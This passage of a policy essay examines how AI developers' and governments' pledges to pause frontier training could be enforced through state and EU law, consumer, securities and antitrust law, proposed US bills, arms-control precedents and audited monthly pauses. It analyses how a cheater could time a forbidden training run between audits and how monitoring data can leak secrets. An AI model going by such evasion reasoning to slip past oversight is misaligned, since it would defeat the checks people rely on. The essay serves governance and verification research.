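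Outside audits may become more common. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that California passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, and that a White House accord from the same month calls for outside auditors but sets no consequences for companies that ignore it. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

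Even a successful case in California might not hurt Northgate much. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 53 minutes of its revenue. If switching off the filter let Northgate release N1 sooner and earn an extra $20 million, a single fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the Attorney General might find several, but it would take more than 20 to outweigh the gain.

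In Europe, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which for Northgate is $300 million, so a 7% chance of paying it would outweigh the $20 million. The Commission can impose it if a company deliberately or negligently gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request for documents. The Commission therefore has both the better access and the larger penalty, though it has had the power to fine these developers for only four months.

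### Rewriting the promise

A safety pledge on a company's website is usually not a contract. Nobody gave the company anything in exchange for it, and the company can change it, as Anthropic did in February.

SB 53 makes such pledges somewhat firmer, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If Northgate had kept training N2 while its framework still promised a pause, it would have faced the same maximum penalty as for the false report. But it changed the framework first, which the law allows as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so saying that competitors are ahead might be enough.

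On a literal reading, the 30 days would also let Northgate amend its framework, carry on training and tell the public four weeks later. A court might decide that the published version still applied until then, but nobody has tested this.

A company can also keep its boldest promises out of the document the law enforces. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. A promise made only in a voluntary policy may fall outside the duty to comply, though a false statement about it could still be illegal. Making pledges enforceable therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

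### When a broken promise is also a lie

A promise includes a claim about the present, namely that the person making it intends to keep it. An English court relied on this in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). A company's directors had borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve the company's buildings and expand the business, but they really wanted it to pay off urgent debts. They argued that they had only described their plans. Lord Justice Bowen replied that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the directors lost.

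American courts also recognise fraud of this kind. If emails from early 2026 showed that Northgate's executives never intended to pause, people who had relied on the promise and lost money might have a case. But if the executives meant it at the time and changed their minds in November, the promise was not a lie. Most of the commitment problems that economists describe are of this second kind, in which someone makes a sincere promise and their incentives later change, so fraud law does not cover them.

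Consumer-protection law is broader because it doesn't always require proof of intent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has also sometimes objected to changed promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, then rented it out and revised its policy. In 2004 the FTC charged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one.

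Northgate's customers would have a weaker complaint than Gateway's, who had already handed over their information. A business that bought access to N1 has received what it paid for. It would have to show that the pause influenced its purchase, and it may have lost nothing when Northgate dropped the pause.

A promise becomes much stronger once a regulator puts it into an order. Facebook settled an FTC case over its privacy promises, and the resulting 2012 order required it to keep them. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. If Northgate settled a case over N1 by accepting an order governing how it trains later models, it could no longer drop that commitment by editing its website.

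Securities law protects investors from materially misleading statements, including some about a company's plans. But US law shields public companies that label a statement as forward-looking and attach meaningful warnings. "We intend to pause, but competition may lead us to reconsider" would be fairly safe. The shield doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a developer going public has to be more careful. Investors might not object to a broken pause anyway, because the share price could easily rise on the news and shareholders who made money would have no losses to sue over.

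### Contracts and licences

Northgate could have made its pledge firmer by putting it in a contract with an investor or a large customer, since it couldn't then change the terms alone. The other party could still release Northgate from the pledge, as with Schelling's house buyer, and outsiders usually couldn't sue. A court would normally award enough money to cover the other party's loss, and it is hard to say what a customer loses when its supplier fails to pause. Northgate could agree in advance to pay $2 billion for a breach, but US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to any likely loss that serves mainly as a punishment, so Schelling's solution of betting against oneself needs careful drafting.

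A licence is stronger because it prohibits release by default. If Northgate needed approval before releasing N2, an unapproved release would be illegal whatever its policy promised. The regulator wouldn't have to prove that Northgate had lied or wait for an accident. It could also ask for evidence before approving the release, when Northgate would be keenest to supply it.

Most of that evidence, such as N2's test results, safeguards and training records, would concern a model that already existed. Pre-approval therefore replaces a promise about N2 with an audit of N2. This works less well for a licence to train, because the regulator has only a plan to examine before training begins. A developer could also train in secret without applying, and the regulator would have to find the run.

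The AI Act has a milder version of advance control. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which may be before training ends. If an evaluation then raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market, and can fine a developer that refuses.

### When competitors promise each other to slow down

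Northgate might have kept its promise if its rivals had agreed to pause as well. But an agreement among competitors to hold back better products could break the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The maximum criminal penalties are a $100 million fine for a company and ten years in prison for an individual, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

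Concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A pause in AI is different in some ways, and a court might weigh its benefits more generously, but no company would want to be the first to test this in court.

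On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

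If the subscribers have only public statements, their case looks weak. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Companies are also generally free to jointly ask the government for regulation, which should help the employees and companies that supported the July letter.

But the legal risk rises as a promise becomes more useful. "We would support a coordinated pause" is vague and fairly safe. "We will stop on 1 March if you do, and here are our training logs" comes closer to reassuring a worried rival, but it also looks much more like an agreement.

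Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which would help companies work out which conversations the government considers acceptable. Guidance wouldn't stop customers from suing, so companies that wanted protection from those lawsuits would still need Congress to pass a law. The simplest such law would require all the companies to slow down, because companies that separately obey a legal limit haven't made an agreement with one another.

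### Bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three main bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

| Bill | Main sponsor or sponsors | Who would do the testing | Main power over future models |
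|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Block releases, limit the growth of capabilities and order emergency halts |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | Require approval before each release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

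The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. When its sponsors published an outline in November, Jacobs said they wanted a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

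Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, though the power to order emergency halts would begin almost at once. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, it would grow 27-fold in those 18 months.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more drastic bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

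A regulator with the power to limit growth would still have to write rules that a court could apply. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several possibilities:

- Companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would amount to a pause.
- They must use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish that research.
- They may use AI in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
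- They must keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month.

An auditor could use company logs to check whether Northgate had broken any of the first three. If it used a six-month-old model to design N2, for example, the auditor could find the jobs and prove when they ran. The risk limit is harder to check because, even in hindsight, nobody could prove that Northgate's work in March had carried a 1.5% risk instead of 0.8%.

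A law could avoid this problem by treating the outside assessors' estimate as final, but Northgate would then pressure the assessors. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk limit would be the best of these rules because it would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down, but it admits that relying on subjective estimates would make the system easier for a hostile or incompetent government to misuse. For a first law, the cruder limits look easier to enforce.

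Companies are lobbying over these choices. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups had asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than companies, set binding standards.

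### Laws about the future

Someone could object that the law routinely binds future behaviour, so a limit on AI training should be no different. Drivers slow down before they reach a speed camera, and drug companies don't sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it.

As the objection says, a promise backed by law can be far more believable than one a company makes alone. But a court punishes Northgate for training N2 only after somebody proves that the training took place. Even when a judge forbids the training in advance, punishment comes only after the company disobeys. A legal limit on future training therefore depends on audits of past training, and has the same problems with hidden chips and missing records.

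Traffic law also works because society can survive the crashes it fails to prevent. The News International reports a similar dispute over AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that existing laws would punish careless companies, and safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Emergency powers and licences partly address this complaint, because they let a regulator act earlier.

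A legislature can also change its mind. New York did so before the RAISE Act took effect. The original Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments signed in March cut both limits by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the politics of overriding state laws can shift within three months. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws.

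Repealing a law ends its limits on future conduct, but under a long-standing federal rule, it doesn't cancel penalties for earlier violations unless Congress expressly says so. If Congress passed a limit on training and repealed it two years later, Northgate could still owe a fine for breaking it in the first year, but would no longer be bound by it in the third.

A statute is still much harder to escape than a company policy. Northgate's board voted to remove the company's promise. To remove a federal limit, the company would normally have to persuade both houses of Congress and the president, and its critics would have time to object.

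## Arms-control treaties as promises about future behaviour

A joint slowdown by the United States and China would resemble an arms-control treaty more than a law such as SB 53, because no court can make either country keep a promise to the other the way a court can fine Northgate for breaking a legal limit on training. Governments have been making arms-control treaties for over a century, often about weapons nobody had yet built.

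| Agreement | Limit | How the parties checked | Way out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Total battleship tonnage; no new ship over 35,000 tons | Spies and news reports | Two years' notice, ending no earlier than December 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or underwater | Each side's own instruments | Three months' notice | Still in force; testing moved underground |
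| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No biological weapons | No inspections | Three months' notice | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites | Six months' notice | The US withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, and intelligence | Six months' notice | The US accused Russia of cheating and withdrew in 2019 |
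| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites | Three months' notice; ten-year term with one extension | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, for North Korea (joined 1985) | No nuclear weapons | IAEA inspections | Three months' notice | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
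| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Caps on uranium enrichment and stockpiles for 15 years | IAEA inspections and continuous monitoring | A party could stop complying over another's unresolved breach | The US left in 2018; Iran exceeded the caps from 2019 |

Secret cheating, proven or alleged, was a problem in three of these eight cases: the Soviet biological programme, Russia's missiles and North Korea. Better verification might have helped in those three, but it could not have saved an agreement that a government left lawfully or broke openly.

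### Limits that rivals could check from outside

The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships and other large warships to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, Foreign Relations of the United States series). The countries also had to scrap existing ships, with six months to remove the guns and other fighting equipment and another year to finish the scrapping.

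The treaty didn't provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that spies and reporters could follow the work, because shipyards built the enormous battleships in the open over several years. A spy might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty was confident of noticing a large one. The limits restrained battleship building for over a decade, while the same countries kept spending on other forces.

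Nuclear testing was harder to limit. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated a permanent ban. Some American officials suspected secret Soviet tests, but the pause ended publicly when Moscow announced on 30 August 1961 that it had resumed testing, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The following year the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, 2003).

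The negotiators' main problem was underground explosions, which instruments couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union suspected they would be spies. In 1960 Washington suggested 20 inspections a year and Moscow offered three, according to a chronology in Time. Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had said eight to ten. Dean had made the remark in an informal conversation without an interpreter.

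By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections and the Soviets were offering three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not scientific calculations. In July Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection, which ruled out a compromise between the two numbers. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

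The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They finished the rest within two weeks. The signatories stopped filling the air with fallout but kept developing weapons through underground tests for another three decades. President Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests.

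Both treaties restricted the forms of competition that rivals could see and left them free to compete in other ways. A limit on large training runs could have the same effect if developers shifted their effort to smaller runs or to using more computation to run finished models.

### A promise that was false when the Soviet Union made it

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site checks and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). It misrepresented its intentions when it signed, as the directors did in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*.

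The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed likely. Western governments had been suspicious since an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the full extent of the programme emerged only after two insiders defected (Chas, 2022).

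The first of them, the director of a major laboratory, reached Britain in October 1989. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to end the programme, while the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that the programme existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to let inspectors into its military laboratories. Negotiations over the details collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

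The Soviets couldn't verify American compliance either. For a time, the US government used a double agent to spread the false story that it still had a secret weapons programme. Leitenberg doubts that the story influenced Soviet policy, but the Soviets had no inspections they could use to disprove it.

Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme years earlier, but a government planning to cheat on that scale might have refused to sign a treaty that allowed inspections.

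The INF Treaty had much stronger checks at first. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections continued for another ten years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile of a forbidden range, which Russia denied. American intelligence had found the alleged violation without inspectors, but Russia kept the missile despite five years of complaints, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

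The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The long delay over the INF Treaty fits this argument, but American officials may instead have delayed because they thought they had a better chance of changing Russia's behaviour inside the treaty than outside it.

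### Governments that left lawfully

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. Ambassador Hiroshi Saito said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the fixed ratios between navies, which allowed it three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage. He added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) regretted the decision but accepted that any country could choose not to renew a treaty.

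In November 1937, ten months after the treaty ended, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. Saito's assurance proved worthless, but the notice period gave the other navies two years to prepare.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in a similar way. The treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, partly because each side might respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that arms control can serve disarmament, stability or national advantage, and that the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue several aims at once. By 2001 President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

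Verification of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had worked well before President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002, and better satellites wouldn't have changed his mind. American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty, and workers later dismantled it.

North Korea used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause in a much less orderly way. In 1993, during the dispute over its false plutonium declaration, it gave three months' notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it ran out. It then agreed with the United States to freeze plutonium production. In 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the freeze broke down. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it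 announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Lawyers still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid.

### Breaking an agreement in the open

In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move invalid. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic, and Russia now stopped exchanging data too. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's warhead limit, but the United States had lost much of its ability to check. The treaty allowed only one extension, which had already been used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

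The Iran deal's terms had expiry dates. The main limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to last about ten years, the caps on enrichment and stockpiles 15, and some monitoring 20 or 25. Supporters thought the limits would buy time. Critics objected that Iran could wait, then expand its programme legally.

In May 2018 President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and restored US sanctions, even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty approved by the Senate, so American officials argued that Trump was free to leave. Iran considered this an open breach of the US promise to lift sanctions. In 2019 Iran openly began exceeding the limits, and IAEA inspectors measured by how much.

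These inspectors gave Iran strong evidence to show that it had kept its promises up to 2018, but inspections could not make the next American president keep his predecessor's promises.

### When inspections reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though arms races are expensive, because an inspector who can confirm that a military base contains no forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Without this trade-off, fear of secret cheating doesn't seem enough to explain why agreements are so rare, since a government could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

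Their model has a state that might secretly build weapons and a rival that monitors it. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the state will keep the agreement if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds before the rival can react, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an unsuccessful one. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, which the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the gain from having the new weapons, compared with getting caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to build them. The state loses its reward if monitoring catches it or if its effort succeeds, because the rival then learns about the new weapons.

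Suppose S is 30, G is 100 and k is 5. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success, the agreement needs monitoring that would catch at least 37.5% of unsuccessful efforts. If the chance of success rises to 30%, the monitoring would have to catch at least about 76% of them.

But each increase in access also gives the rival more military information. Suppose that any monitoring with a detection rate above 60% would reveal so much that the rival would rather exploit what it had learned than keep the agreement. In the first case, the two governments can agree on any detection rate between 37.5% and 60%. In the second, any monitoring strict enough for one government would reveal too much about the other.

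In the model, the two sides could always reach an agreement if inspections exposed no other secrets, however tempting the weapons were. With perfect monitoring, each side would see a violation by the other immediately and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

History offers several examples of the trade-off. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of armies and air forces. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few supplies its forces had, which its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about their defences in the Philippines. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces because, according to Coe and Vaynman, he feared the United States would use the information to overthrow him.

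In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspecting almost any missile site at any time, then realised it couldn't safely give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. It later asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections and mostly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. Both sides reached an agreement knowing that the narrower inspections could miss some violations.

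### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, explain why some technologies make this trade-off worse. Their first question is whether an outsider can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use. They also ask how widely the military and the economy use it, because inspectors of a widespread technology will see many unrelated secrets. The combinations look like this:

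| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites can do much of the checking | Warships: governments rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: governments have accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones and cyber weapons: governments have rarely agreed on limits |

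A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as Daley points out. An inspector would have to look closely to tell which it was making, and could learn trade secrets by doing so. A uranium enrichment plant can also serve civilian or military purposes, but its inspectors learn little about the country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI with biotechnology and cyber weapons in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. They consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed, because verifying limits on general-purpose models would probably require access to algorithms, training data and plans for the models' use. They suggest instead that leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree to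 make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it separate hardware or technical markers. That might preserve the option of limiting military AI later, but it wouldn't slow the development of more capable models.

Their argument is strongest against a ban that covers military AI but not civilian AI. A pause on every training run above a certain size would be easier to verify, because inspectors wouldn't need to know what the model was for, but it would require countries to give up valuable civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar possibility from the 1920s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and violations would have been easy to spot, but nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries.

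Inspectors would still need to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as serving customers. They might also see military secrets in a data centre that did both military and civilian work.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that these difficulties make one another worse in AI. He considers a modest agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain amount of compute before it starts. Declared runs could go ahead under monitoring, so each country would have warning of the other's runs without either having to stop.

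Even this could go wrong in the following way:

1. To check the declarations, each government asks for data on the other's chips, networks and workloads. The data could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work.
2. Fearing espionage, each government limits the data it supplies.
3. With less data, neither can be sure that the other is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home say that it is unverifiable and demand a higher standard.
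4. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

Daley thinks AI makes the cycle faster because better analysis can extract more from the same data. That analysis may reveal a hidden training run, but also a laboratory's schedule or the weak points in a country's computing supply. A government also has to consider what a rival that stores the data today could learn from it in ten years. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

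Kimpson's monitor detects training from a chip's supply current. Someone who collected such readings from a whole data centre to check compliance with a treaty could also see when a company started each experiment and how long it ran.

The political part of the loop resembles the test-ban debate. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig one secretly. Physics limited the range of reasonable answers, but how much risk to accept was a political judgment.

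The historical record doesn't fully support Daley. The United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded from 20 to seven during the test-ban talks. In the INF negotiations, the two governments escaped the loop by deciding that they needed less access than they had thought. AI may be different because its monitoring tools improve so quickly, but nobody has yet negotiated an AI agreement in enough detail to find out.

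Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that separates the answer to the compliance question from all other information and lets the inspected country check what information left the site. He also wants a panel trusted by both sides to test ways of cheating before opponents can exaggerate them. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for a comprehensive test ban. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, and he expects his measures to slow the loop rather than stop it.

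### Data centres compared with missile silos

Missile silos were easy to limit partly because they are big, fixed objects that satellites can find, and large data centres share this quality. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could borrow from START, a US–Soviet missile treaty, by having countries exchange data and promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring.

But a silo has only one purpose, whereas a data centre can serve customers, train a model and analyse intelligence on the same day. Counting data centres therefore shows a country's capacity, not whether it is obeying a limit on training. Inspectors would need a test as narrow as the INF sensor's, one that could show whether a training run had stayed under its compute limit without exposing the model or the other work on the chips. The sampled proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose might eventually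 do this.

Disarmament is much harder to verify for software than for missiles. Inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile and know that it was gone, but a company that deleted a model's weights in front of them might still have another copy. A treaty can limit the number of missiles a country keeps, but an AI treaty would have to concentrate on stopping forbidden models before anyone finished training them.

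Leaving an AI treaty would also bring results sooner than leaving a naval treaty did. Japan had to give two years' notice, and building and commissioning the *Yamato* took another four years. A country that left an AI treaty with its chips ready could finish the 90-day training run described earlier three months after its obligations ended, or within days at the largest known data centre.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that building weapons costs money, but training AI can bring in money because a company can sell access to the model. If the secret effort in the example above earned 5 instead of costing 5, and nothing else changed, the detection rate needed for an agreement would rise from 37.5% to about 79%.

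The balance of power may also differ between nuclear weapons and AI. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, so a few extra missiles wouldn't decide a war. If leaders believe the winner of the AI race will gain a lasting advantage, the leading country has much less reason to accept even a system of warnings.

### The treaties that nobody signed

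Eight well-known agreements are a poor sample for judging how often promises of restraint work. They leave out every negotiation that failed, often over verification.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The talks failed, but a similar negotiation produced the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side check compliance without inspectors. Missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar-looking pads, but by the end of the decade it was putting missiles in silos. The superpowers also tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

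Counting only signed treaties can understate how often verification causes problems in arms control. Suppose governments hold 20 negotiations, and 12 fail because the two sides can't agree on inspections. The other eight lead to treaties, and secret cheating undermines two of them. Verification problems then affect two of the eight treaties (25%), but 14 of the 20 negotiations (70%).

Secret cheating was a factor in only three of the eight real cases, but this doesn't show that verification is a minor problem. Governments tend to avoid agreements that would be easy to cheat on, so some of the worst verification problems never reach the treaty stage. If AI is as hard to inspect as Vaynman and Volpe believe, rivals most likely won't sign a strict limit.

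Historians write more about treaties that collapse than about ones that hold, which can make treaties look less reliable than they are. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent, gets little attention, perhaps because countries have mostly obeyed it. But some countries may sign limits on things they never intended to do, and their compliance is then weak evidence that a treaty could restrain a government that badly wanted to break it.

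A change of government can help arms control as well as threaten existing promises. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to a New Books Network summary, that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. New leaders took the United States out of the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal, but the Soviet Union accepted serious inspections of its missiles only after Gorbachev came to power.

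## Checking a pause and making it last

A promise to pause AI training for ten years would have to survive at least one change of American president, and the Iran nuclear deal did not survive one. A series of short pauses, each audited before the next begins, would require a smaller commitment from both sides.

### A pause in monthly instalments

Suppose two governments agree that for 30 days neither will carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and they renew the agreement each month if auditors find no violations in either country's data centres. Each government then only has to trust the other to comply until the next audit.

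How well this works depends on three lengths of time. A is the interval between audits. R is the response time, from the audit until the chips actually stop, which includes examining the evidence, arguing about it and cutting the power. T is how long the forbidden run takes. A cheat who knows the schedule will start just after an audit, so the auditors can be sure of stopping the run before it finishes only if:

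A + R < T

Take the 90-day run on 50,000 chips, with monthly audits and a 14-day response. The auditors find the run on day 30 and the power goes off on day 44, when the run is about half finished. The honest government has fallen at most 44 days behind. The largest known data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could finish the same run in three days, which changes the result:

| Chips | Training time | Audit interval | Response time | What happens |
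|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 90 days | 30 days | 14 days | The power goes off on day 44 |
| 50,000 | 90 days | 90 days | 14 days | The run finishes 14 days before the power goes off |
| 1.5 million | 3 days | 30 days | 14 days | The run finishes 27 days before the audit |
| 1.5 million | 3 days | 1 day | 14 days | Auditors find the run on day 1, but it finishes on day 3 |
| 1.5 million | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day | The power goes off on day 2 |

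Audits can't stop a training run that starts and finishes between two of them. Even daily audits don't help if the run finishes while the governments are still arguing about what to do.

If inspectors stop a training run halfway, the cheater can still keep the checkpoint and train it further after the next audit. Auditors therefore have to count the compute already used to train that checkpoint towards the limit.

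Unannounced inspections make it harder for a cheat to choose a safe moment. Suppose 225,000 chips could finish the run in 20 days and the response takes 14, so an inspector has to arrive within the first six days for the run to be stopped in time. With fixed monthly audits, a cheat who starts the day after an audit can finish before the next one. If inspections come at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that one falls within the six-day window is 1 − e^(−6/30), or about 18%, which is still too low to rely on.

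Responding to a violation will often be the slowest part. The United States complained about Russia's missile for five years before it left the INF Treaty. OpenAI's automatic pause, by contrast, begins after 30 minutes because nobody has to approve it. Governments could agree beforehand that a failed audit triggers an immediate power cut and that any argument comes afterwards.

### What inspectors would have to check

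The word "pause" covers several designs, which ask very different things of inspectors:

| Design | What inspectors check on the known chips | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Shut data centres down | Whether the chips have power | No AI work |
| Run finished models only | Whether permitted models account for nearly all the work | Serving customers |
| Train below a limit | The size of each run, and whether several runs are really one | Serving customers and smaller training runs |
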